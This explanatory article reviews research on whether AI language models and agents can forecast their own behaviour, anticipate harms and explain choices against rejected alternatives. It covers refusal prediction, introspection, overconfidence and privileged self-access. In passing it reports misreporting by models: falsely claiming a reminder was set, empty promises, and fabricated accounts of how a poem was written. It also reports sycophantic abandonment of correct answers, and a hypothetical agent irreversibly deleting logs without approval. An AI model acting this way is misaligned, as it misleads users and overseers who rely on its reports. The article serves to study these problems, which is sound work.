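# Whether AI systems can predict their own behaviour in unusual conditions and explain choices against rejected alternatives

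## What would an AI system have to know about itself?

Self-prediction is an AI system's forecast of what it will do, or would do, in a given situation. Two other abilities draw on it. Foresight about harm means working out what damage an action could cause, and justification by comparison means explaining a choice by reference to the options the system rejected. Researchers study these abilities mostly in language models and in the software agents that companies build on them, because people now let such agents run commands, send messages and change files with nobody watching each step. An operator who could ask an agent beforehand "what would you do if you could not reach me?" and rely on the answer would have a simple safeguard.

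Whether the answer deserves that reliance is largely an empirical question. All three abilities depend on counterfactual claims about what the system would do, what would happen next, and what would have changed its choice. Researchers can directly test claims about the system's own behaviour by setting up the situation, running the system and observing what it does.

### Behaviour as a distribution

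A language model takes a text x as input and gives each possible response y a probability, π(y | x). It then draws one response from those probabilities, so a second run on the same input may produce a different response. People loosely call this whole distribution the model's behaviour on x.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and passes the results back to the model in a loop. An operator cares about how the model and harness behave together. The same model will behave differently in a harness that blocks file deletion than in one that permits it, so a forecast that covers only the model can be wrong about the agent.

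Researchers score a self-prediction against the system's measured behaviour, which is what it does when run, usually over several samples. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Zeng and colleagues asked the model for a short function that finds how deeply the parentheses in a string are nested, and sampled five programs. Only one called a built-in Python function from a fixed list, but in a separate query the model put the chance of such a call at 92 per cent. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but if that rate were 92 per cent, a set of five would include at most one such call about once in 5,000 tries. The researchers picked this transcript to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often the model errs.

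The query was separate so that the model could not see its earlier prediction and simply act it out. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, a language model works as a memoryless function, keeping nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software puts the earlier text back into the prompt. A tester can therefore hide the prediction from the model by opening a fresh context, a new session that does not include the earlier text.

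Self-prediction is hard because a model asked "what would you do in situation x?" is processing the question, which is a different input from x itself. Its forecast and its action therefore come from different distributions. The same network computes both, but nothing in its construction guarantees that the forecast will match the action.

### Being right about oneself, and how

A self-model is whatever in a system lets it answer questions about its own behaviour correctly, wherever the information comes from. This definition is deliberately undemanding, and a system can "know" something about itself in this sense without being aware. Zeng and colleagues likewise count a model as successful when its reports match its observed behaviour, whether it introspected, used hints in the wording of the question or relied on what is generally true of language models.

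Discussions of machine self-knowledge often confuse a system's ability to answer correctly about its own behaviour with two stronger abilities. The first is privileged access, which means knowing something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence does not. The second is reporting internal states, which means correctly describing what happens inside the system while it works. A system can answer correctly about its behaviour without either. For example, a model given a file of its past answers may predict its next one well, but so could anyone else who read the file, and neither would need to know anything about the computation that produced those answers.

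Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account ran from brainstorming to revision and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the account was most likely a complete fabrication, patterned on people's descriptions of writing in the training data. A model that invented such an account could still correctly predict that its next elephant poem will rhyme, so predicting behaviour doesn't require meeting this standard for introspection.

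Their other case separates the two stronger abilities. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it had such a setting and asked whether the value was high or low. In the run they print at a low value, the model's estimate was "relatively low", and the reason given was the consistency of its recent responses. In the run at a high value, the response was that no such setting existed. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text that the estimate was based on. But a person reading the same transcript could have made the same guess, so even a true report of an internal setting need not involve privileged access.

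The source of a forecast starts to matter in unusual conditions, even to an operator who only wants the forecast to be correct. A forecast based on general knowledge of language models is reliable only where this particular model behaves like the others. Privileged access would help where the model differs, if models have such access. Van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence to be mixed and to suggest limited access at best. The way to test for it is to compare a model's forecasts of itself with an outsider's forecasts of that model.

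### What each task requires

In this invented case, a maintenance agent looks after a company's server at night. It is one o'clock, the nightly backup starts at two, and the disk is too full for the backup to run. Old log files take up most of the space. The agent can delete them, which takes seconds and cannot be undone. It can compress them, which keeps their contents but takes forty to eighty minutes. Or it can leave everything alone and wait for the administrator. Its instructions do not cover the situation, so it messages the administrator but gets no reply.

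To predict a week in advance what it would do on such a night, the agent would need a model of its own policy, the rule (usually probabilistic) that determines which action it takes in a given situation. Knowing the right thing to do is not enough. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" in language models: a model can write out a correct algorithm for a problem and then make mistakes when carrying it out. An agent may similarly say "I would always ask before deleting anything" because that describes good practice, and then delete the logs when the situation arises. A good forecast for the invented agent would be more like "compress in six runs out of ten, delete in three, wait in one", which a tester could compare with the measured behaviour.

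Foreseeing hazards takes more. The agent needs a world model, which predicts how the environment will change after an action: how long compression will take on this disk, whether the backup fails if the space is short, whether anyone will want the old logs next month. It also needs a forecast of its own later actions, and this requirement is easy to overlook. Compression looks like the safe choice because it destroys nothing. But suppose that on 30 per cent of nights it is still running shortly before two, and that the agent, finding itself in that position, deletes the logs 80 per cent of the time. Then

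P(logs lost | compress) = P(too slow | compress) × π(delete | too slow) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The first factor depends on the server and the second on the agent. An agent that modelled the server perfectly but wrongly believed that it would itself wait if time ran short would estimate the risk as zero. Each further step adds another such pair of factors, so the agent's errors about itself can build up alongside its errors about the world as the prediction horizon (the number of steps ahead it forecasts) grows.

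Suppose the agent has deleted the logs, and in the morning the administrator asks why it did not compress them. Compression is a rejected alternative, an option the agent could have taken and did not. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one option over another, and to give a true one the agent must know what would have changed its choice. "Because compression might not have finished by two" implies that the agent would have compressed the logs if the backup had been set for six o'clock. A tester can move the backup to six, leave everything else as it was and run the agent again in fresh contexts. If it still deletes the logs, lack of time did not decide the choice. The administrator could also have asked why the agent did not wait. That question would need a different answer, probably about the backup, because a reason for rejecting one alternative may not apply to another.

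The morning's explanation therefore requires the agent to predict what it would have done in a slightly different situation, and the estimate of risk requires it to predict what it would do in a situation that has not arisen yet. An agent that predicts its own behaviour badly is unlikely to do either task well, except by luck or by repeating a plausible account from elsewhere.

### What makes a condition unusual

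Some inputs are unusual because they are unfamiliar, meaning rare or absent in the system's training and testing. The invented agent might encounter a storage system released after its training ended. Records of its past conduct would be a poor guide because they contain nothing similar, and its testers would have no measurements of its behaviour there. The agent's policy and any self-model it has must both generalise to the new case, and they may do so in different ways.

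An input can also look ordinary but lie close to a decision boundary, where a small change flips the system's choice. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, again chosen as a failure, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to write a function that returns the largest element of a list. It used Python's built-in function in three of five samples and wrote a loop in the other two. The researchers then added a request to introduce three helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. The request did not call for a loop, but all five new samples contained one. When asked whether the edit would make a difference, the model answered "No", saying it would probably keep the built-in function and add the variables as dummies. That was a reasonable guess about a sensible programmer, but with an original split of three to two, a small change was enough to reverse the majority. A forecaster who did not know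 about the split had no reason to expect the reversal.

High stakes and pressure also make it hard for a system to predict its own behaviour. A deadline, an angry user or the prospect of serious loss may push it towards actions it would not otherwise take, and people usually ask what it would do in an emergency when there isn't one. The prompt describes the emergency in a sentence or two, whereas a real emergency would fill the agent's context with failed commands, unanswered messages and signs that time is running out. Predictions are also hard to test, because testers don't want to risk a real company's only copy of its data, and a staged emergency may differ from a real one in ways that affect the agent's behaviour.

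These conditions can occur together. In the invented example, the agent is under pressure because the administrator isn't responding, its instructions don't cover the case, and a ten-minute difference in the estimated compression time could change its decision.

### How people do at the same tasks

Psychological studies of people suggest that self-knowledge does not come automatically with intelligence. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, found that participants consistently overestimated how likely they were to act generously but predicted other people's behaviour considerably more accurately. In the paper's first study, as described in Dunning's *The paradox of knowing* (2013), 83 per cent of the students asked expected to buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, and they expected 56 per cent of their peers to do so. The proportion who bought one was 43 per cent.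 In another of the experiments, according to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), students predicted that they would give away about half of a $5 fee and that others would give about $1.80; the average gift was $1.53. Epley and Dunning attribute part of the error to how participants used base rates, the frequencies with which people in general do something. Participants readily used base rates to predict what others would do but were unwilling to apply them to themselves.

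A later study that Dunning describes bears more closely on unusual conditions. Students heard about an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and they estimated who would help pick them up. They put their own chance of helping at roughly 90 per cent, whether alone or in a group of three. For other students, they predicted a fall from 72 per cent alone to 50 per cent in the group. When the researchers ran the experiment, the rate fell from 50 per cent to 23 per cent. The students overestimated how often others would help in both settings, but they came close to predicting how much being in a group would reduce helping, an effect they had not expected in themselves.

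This evidence concerns socially desirable acts, much of it comes from American students, and not everyone shows the bias. Dunning also reports a study of children at a summer school in Mallorca. Children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave away on average as many sweets as they had predicted, while those from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave away many fewer than they had predicted. Learning from human writing is not enough reason to assume that a language model flatters itself in the same way. But the same method can be applied to models, comparing a model's forecast about itself with its forecast about others and with what actually happens.

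The classic source on explanations is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. In another study, students read a harrowing passage from a novel, some with a description of a messy crib and some without. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read it were sure that it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using general theories about what is likely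 to cause what, the same theories an onlooker would use. They argued that when an explanation is correct, it is because the theory happens to fit.

They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate about their own mental processes. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. Part of the difficulty was that nobody can send the same shopper back to the same moment with the stockings in a different order. An experimenter can do almost exactly that with a language model, by changing the order of the options and running the model again in a fresh context.

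## How is self-prediction tested, and where does it fail first?

In the standard test, testers ask a model what it would do with an input, give it the same input as a real request in a fresh context, and compare the prediction with the response. The results depend on whether testers ask for a yes or no, a probability, or the text of the response, and on whether they run the input once or many times. They also depend on the rule for sorting free-text responses into the categories used in the prediction, since a reply such as "I can't help with that, but here is some safety information" may or may not count as a refusal.

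### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a tester adds a distracting sentence to each of a thousand prompts and asks a model every time whether the addition will change its answer. If the answer changes in 5 per cent of cases, the model can reply "no change" a thousand times and score 95 per cent without considering a single prompt. Zeng and colleagues use the same figures to argue for comparing every score with that of a dummy predictor, a simple rule that knows only the overall frequencies. For a yes-or-no question the dummy always gives the more common answer, and for a numerical question it always gives the average. The skill score is the difference:

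skill = score of the model's forecasts − score of the dummy predictor.

The skill score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the forecasts were no better than the dummy's. The model above that scored 95 per cent has a skill of 0. A model that changes its answers half the time and correctly forecasts 70 per cent of the outcomes has a skill of 0.20, despite its lower raw score. Testers have to work out the dummy's score separately for each model, because models differ in how often they show each behaviour.

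### Predicting refusals

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and it is easy to ask a model in advance whether it will refuse. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote or collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests had five levels, from safe educational questions to plainly harmful demands. Two paraphrases of each request brought the total to 900 prompts. The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama also received some additional variants.

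Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and judged how harmful the request was. It then received the request in a fresh context. An automated classifier sorted the response into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the main analysis counted both kinds of refusal as "refused".

Overall accuracy does not show which kind of mistake a model makes, so Gondil also used signal detection theory, a method from psychology for scoring yes-or-no judgements. The hit rate H is the share of actual refusals that the model had forecast. The false-alarm rate F is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly forecast a refusal. Two quantities follow:

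d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the forecasts separate requests the model will refuse from those it will answer, and is 0 when they do not separate them at all. Bias, c, is negative when the model leans towards forecasting refusal and positive when it leans towards forecasting an answer.

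GPT-5.2's published values correspond to a hit rate of about 0.846 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.084. This means it correctly predicted about 85 per cent of its refusals and wrongly predicted a refusal for about 8 per cent of the requests it answered. These rates give z(H) = 1.02 and z(F) = −1.38, so d′ = 1.02 + 1.38 = 2.40 and c = −½ (1.02 − 1.38) = 0.18.

The table gives the main results. "Mostly answered" and "mostly refused" cover requests near the decision boundary, which a model refused in some wordings and answered in others.

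| Model | Overall accuracy | Mostly answered | Mostly refused | d′ | c | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 |

Base rates account for much of the high overall accuracy. Gondil does not compute a skill score, but the published error counts allow a rough estimate of how far each model's accuracy exceeds that of a baseline that always forecasts an answer. GPT-5.2 made 55 misses and 45 false alarms. If the misses were about 15 per cent of its refusals, it refused about 360 of 900 prompts, so the baseline would have been right 60 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2's skill is about 0.29. Claude Sonnet 4 made only 3 misses and 60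 false alarms. The same calculation suggests that it refused about 27 per cent of prompts, which gives a baseline of 73 per cent and a skill of about 0.20. Sonnet 4 was therefore more accurate but less skilled. However, it also had less room to improve on its baseline, and both models achieved a little under three quarters of the possible improvement, so on this evidence they predict their own refusals about equally well.

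Llama's sensitivity is harder to interpret because the published numbers conflict. Its d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of about 22 per cent, but its forecasts were wrong for 31 per cent of the prompts in the group it almost always answered, and nearly all of those errors must be false alarms. The high d′ is probably best set aside. Both sets of figures still show that Llama forecasts far more refusals than it makes.

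All four models did much worse near the boundary between answering and refusing. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 96.4 per cent on requests it consistently answered and 66.0 per cent on those it mostly answered. The boundary fell among requests written as "likely harmful", rather than among those written as "borderline", as their designer had expected. The "borderline" requests led to refusals only 0.3 per cent of the time, so forecasting an answer was nearly always correct. The "likely harmful" ones led to refusals 57 per cent of the time, and errors peaked there. Sonnet 4 made wrong forecasts for 20.7 per cent of them, against 9.0 per cent of the "borderline" ones. Testers who want to examine a model near its boundary have to run the model to find it.

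Confidence ratings would be a useful warning if they fell in the difficult cases. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence departs from actual success. In scoring models' confidence in their exam answers, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the averages within the bin. Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts. It gives 80 of them a confidence of 95 per cent and gets 68 of those right, which is 85 per cent. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 60 per cent and gets 12 right, exactly as it should. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

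Gondil reports values from 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.216 for Llama, but doesn't explain how to convert a rating from 1 to 5 into a probability. The results at the top rating are easier to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 rated 85 per cent of its forecasts 5, and 98.3 per cent of those were right. An operator could reasonably act on the forecasts rated 5 and send the rest to a person, as Gondil recommends. The same policy would miss most of GPT-5.2's errors, since 80 per cent of them came with a rating of 5. Llama did worse when it was most confident, and only 76.3 per cent of its forecasts rated 5 were right.

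### Does variable behaviour excuse the errors?

Gondil argues that accuracy falls near the boundary because the model's behaviour there is variable and therefore harder to predict, not because introspection as such fails. This is partly right for yes-or-no forecasts. If a model refuses a request in two runs out of three, the best forecast is "refuse", and it will be wrong a third of the time however good the self-model is.

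Most requests in the study had three wordings, so a typical boundary request was one that the model refused once or twice out of three. A forecaster who knew only which way each request leaned, and gave the same answer for all three wordings, would score about 67 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0 and 69.1 per cent, so its forecasts added almost no information about individual wordings. The two Claude models did somewhat better than this forecaster, at 75 to 79 per cent. Llama's results rest on only 18 boundary requests.

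A forecaster can state the right probability even when behaviour varies. Weather forecasters who say "67 per cent chance of rain" are doing their job well if it rains on two thirds of such days. Similarly, if a model refuses a request two times in three, a forecast of 67 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for a forecast of 100 per cent. A self-model that identified the uncertain cases would have the lower error and would also give those cases low confidence ratings.

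GPT-5.2 was often overconfident about boundary requests, on which its own behaviour was divided. Gondil's accuracy figures imply that about 74 of its 100 wrong forecasts concerned these requests, and it gave 80 of the 100 the highest confidence rating. At least 54 must therefore be fully confident errors about boundary requests. Sonnet 4.5 did better, giving the top rating to only about a third of its wrong forecasts. Randomness in a model's behaviour makes some errors at the boundary unavoidable, but it doesn't justify high confidence in those forecasts.

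Gondil ran each wording once, so when a model refused one wording and answered another, the cause could have been the wording or chance. If it was the wording, a good enough self-model could have predicted every outcome. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept the wording fixed and gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, under four temperature settings and five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws). For 18 to 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. At the highest temperature, changing only the seed changed the label for 13 to 24 per cent of prompts.

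These are much smaller models than Gondil's, and some of the changes came from the language model that graded the responses. The results still show why a single run is a weak measure. For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, one run matched the verdict from many runs 90.3 per cent of the time. A tester who scored forecasts against single runs would therefore mark about one in ten correct forecasts of that model's usual behaviour as wrong.

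The definition of a refusal can matter even more. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9 to 56.8 per cent, below Llama's 79.7. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest, and a yes-or-no question about refusing doesn't specify whether such a reply counts. Gondil spot-checked the classifier and found full agreement on clearly safe requests, but the boundary cases have not yet had a formal human check. A better test of the boundary would have the model estimate its probability of refusing, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) does for conduct under pressure, and compare that estimate with how often it refuses over many runs of exactly the same prompt.

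### Words, choices and associations

A harmful request usually looks harmful, so general knowledge of how chatbots behave goes a long way in predicting refusals. Other experiments ask about behaviour that is harder to guess. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models three tests:

- **Associations.** A model lists five words that it associates with a target word. In another session it sees some candidate words and picks those it expects to be on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 63 per cent of candidates correctly.
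- **Restrictions.** A model forecasts whether it will answer each of about 1,000 questions, some of them dangerous and some harmless. It later judges for itself whether its response did so. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32 per cent.
- **Difficulty.** A model sees four exam questions with their answers and ranks them by how hard it will find them. Larger models put about 70 per cent of pairs in the right order, and smaller ones about 60 per cent.

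o4-mini had the highest average over all three tests, at 73 per cent. Ezra and colleagues compare every score with a guessing rate of 50 per cent, which ignores the base rates. In the association test, most candidate words were not on the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50 per cent, and o4-mini's 63 per cent may reflect little or no skill. The models' main error in that test was expecting too many words to appear. In the restriction test, the main error for nearly all of them was predicting that they would give no answer and then giving one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama tended towards the same error in Gondil's study.

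In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) treat introspection as computing a property of the model's own policy in a given state without first producing the output. They call this policy introspection if the property depends only on the policy, and mechanistic introspection if it also depends on the network's parameters, as a report about an internal activation would. Their benchmark tests only policy introspection, which they divide by what the model has to work out. Short-term introspection means predicting the next few words, long-term introspection means predicting where a longer process will end up, and inverse introspection means inferring which input probably caused a given output.

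In the short-term test, a model predicted a particular word of its coming answer, such as the second or third, without a chance to reason first. Scores ranged from 38 per cent for Nous Research's Hermes 4 405B to 60 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. One inverse test showed a model a text it had written and asked which of several similar prompts had produced it. Scores ranged from 36 to 61 per cent. The paper's main text describes five candidate prompts, but the printed instructions show three, so random guessing could score 20 or 33 per cent. The lowest scores could therefore be well above chance or barely above it. In another inverse test, a model wrote clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the same model guessed it. Every model scored above 90 per cent, which mainly shows that the clues were good.

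The long-term test used 196 ethical dilemmas with two options. A model reasoned through each dilemma ten times and gave its probability of choosing either option, which yielded an average distribution p. Without reasoning, it then predicted what its later self would conclude (p′), and in a separate query it gave an immediate answer of its own (p*). Naphade and colleagues compared the distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

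KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q departs from p. If a model gives option A 80 per cent after reasoning, a prediction of 70 per cent has a divergence of 0.03 and an immediate answer of 50 per cent has one of 0.19. In GPT-5.2 the predictions were much closer to the reasoned answers than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term policy before it reasons.

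The prediction prompt may instead simply lead the model to weigh the dilemma more carefully, because the model reads that a detailed, step-by-step analysis is coming. Naphade and colleagues found evidence consistent with this explanation when they examined the internals of another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Under the prediction prompt, one layer spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and they conjecture that this produced a broader analysis. The test also compares two stated probabilities, and nobody observed the model acting on either.

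The paper also reports that models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), which would be hard to explain by general knowledge alone. But the paper looks like an early draft, with a placeholder in its reference list and the mismatch in the number of prompts, so the result needs to be independently replicated.

### Forecasting success and failure

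Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to give the correct answer and the reason it expected to fail. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant and said that this required recalling very precise digits. When the researchers gave the models their own questions, nearly all of the models answered correctly.

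The paper gives examples but no counts. The task was harder than it sounds because the model had to supply the correct answer, so it couldn't choose a fact it didn't know. It needed a question that it could answer while writing it but would fail later, such as one about a random number it had just generated. Ezra and colleagues point out that no model thought of this. Even so, choosing the capital of France as a question it would fail was a poor prediction, and the reason given for the choice describes a mistake that the model did not make.

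The models in that exercise underestimated themselves, but agents working on longer tasks overestimate themselves. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Before any work began, another agent built on the same model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99 per cent, but it succeeded in 22 per cent of the tasks. Estimates were still too high when agents reviewed a finished solution, averaging 73 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, against success rates of 35 and 27 per cent.

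A model could generally overestimate its chances of success and still give lower estimates for riskier tasks. The early estimates distinguished riskier tasks from safer ones only slightly. In pairs of one successful and one failed task, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the successful task the higher estimate 64 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro did so 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With 100 tasks, even Claude's result is statistically compatible with guessing.

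The two studies find errors in opposite directions, but in both, the models gave reasons based on the task. In one, the reason was that exact digits are hard to remember, and in the other, that a clearly described bug with an obvious fix should be easy to repair. These reasons are sensible, but they would apply to almost anyone attempting the task, and neither draws on how the particular model tends to perform.

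### Promises the deployment cannot keep

An agent also predicts its own behaviour, without being asked to, whenever it promises to do something later. If a chatbot replies "I will remind you tomorrow" but its software runs the model only when the user writes, the prediction is false. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. The agent may lack the means (a promise to send an email without an email tool), or it may not be running at the promised time. It may also promise something on behalf of a person it cannot contact. A tester can identify all of these from the reply and the agent's configuration, without waiting for the promised time.

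Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, including reminders, callbacks and things to remember for next time. They tested four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B). With no tools and no information about the software around them, these models failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. Most failures were empty promises, but 8.7 per cent of all replies claimed that the action had already happened, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies, because it usually explained what it couldn't do. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the replies, including its own.

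Human annotators found that this grader flagged too many replies. The open models' failure rate is still at least 31.5 per cent after removing every disputed case and adding nothing for the failures the grader missed. Just over half of the requests came from handwritten templates, which produced more failures than requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands, where the models failed 26.2 per cent of the time.

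Tang and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they had not been told how their software worked. They added a few plain sentences to the instructions, telling the model that it ran only when the user sent a message and could not act in between. The failure rate fell from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent, so missing information explains a large part of the problem but not all of it. A stricter instruction, which forbade promises without a matching tool call, removed most failures but also made the models decline more reminders that they could have set. Checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones worked about as well, with less of this side effect.

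Giving the agents a scheduling tool lowered the failure rate to 14.8 per cent. Once they had the tool, the same sentences about the software made no detectable difference. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the agents did not call the scheduler for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it. They could have kept these promises. For example, an agent wrote that it would remind the user at nine, then ended its turn without setting the reminder.

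## Does a model know anything about itself that an outsider does not?

An outsider has to forecast a model's behaviour by extrapolating from what it has done before. In unusual conditions, such as the maintenance agent's first night with a new storage system, there may be no record to extrapolate from.

The agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its harness already determine how likely it is to delete, compress or wait on the new system, and the same weights produce its forecast. If the forecast could draw on those weights in the right way, it could in principle be correct without any record of past behaviour. Privileged access would therefore be most valuable in unfamiliar situations. Researchers look for it by giving an outsider as much evidence about a model as they can, then checking whether the model still predicts itself better.

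### Two models, one target

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the experiment that later studies of privileged access still argue about. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model to predict, it runs as follows:

1. The researchers run Llama on many prompts and note a simple property of each response, such as its second character, whether it is an even number, or whether it picks the more wealth-seeking of two options.
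2. They fine-tune Llama (train it further) on questions that describe a prompt as hypothetical and ask for the property, with the recorded property as the correct answer. The result is M1.
3. This training shifts Llama's behaviour slightly, so they record M1's responses and fine-tune a different model, GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of examples about M1. The result is M2.
4. Both models forecast M1's responses to kinds of prompt that neither saw in this training, and the researchers score the forecasts against what M1 does in a fresh context.

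Each model trained on 30,000 examples and had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. M2 represents a well-informed outsider because it trained on as many examples of M1's behaviour as M1 did and lacks only M1's weights. If the forecasts came from the training examples alone, M1 should have no consistent advantage over M2. The researchers also swapped the roles, making Llama the outsider and GPT-4o the target.

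| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the outsider's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it did not arise simply because one model was better at the task. Llama predicted Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples, so a lack of examples does not explain the gap. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

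The advantage is real, but the forecasts are not very good. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 32.6 per cent of the time, roughly what a dummy predictor would score. After training, its skill relative to that baseline was about 0.17, and it still got half of these small questions wrong.

M1's forecasts also reflected how likely its different responses were, although its training examples recorded only the top response to each prompt. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. The second letter is "a" 70 per cent of the time, so a well-calibrated model asked to forecast that letter would answer "a" in 70 per cent of its attempts. Binder and colleagues sampled forecasts and responses 20 times per prompt and compared the proportions. On a task about lists of animals, the average gap was 23.0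 for untrained Llama, 21.3 for the outsider and 8.7 for Llama trained on itself, though Llama did less well on other properties. Each forecast is a single answer with no probability attached, so an operator would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour to see whether its forecasts would change to match. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. On other prompts where this changed its responses, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. For forecasts of whether its chosen option would fit a given ethical stance, the figures were 76 and 24 per cent.

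A model that had memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour. This matters because companies update their models, which makes an outsider's records out of date. Binder and colleagues call the evidence indirect. They compared the model's forecasts with its new and old behaviour, and an outsider that saw the same 1,000 responses might also have predicted some of the change.

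### Where the advantage disappears

Even after training, the models did no better than the dummy predictor at forecasting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. These properties all depend on a long response, whereas the successful forecasts were mostly about a word or a number.

The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which matters more for safety. For example, a model may abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Llama, trained to predict its own sycophantic behaviour, was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5 per cent of the time. Llama therefore had a useful self-model of this behaviour, with a skill of about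 0.25, but no privileged access, so an operator could have used either model to predict Llama's sycophancy.

The training did not carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge either. The tests used new prompts but the same properties as the training, so a model that had learned to predict the second character of a sentence was predicting the second character of an animal's name. On a separate benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves and their circumstances, the trained models improved on one task that resembled their training, but not consistently on the rest. These results give no reason to expect that a model trained this way could predict whether it would delete the logs.

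### Simulation or rephrasing?

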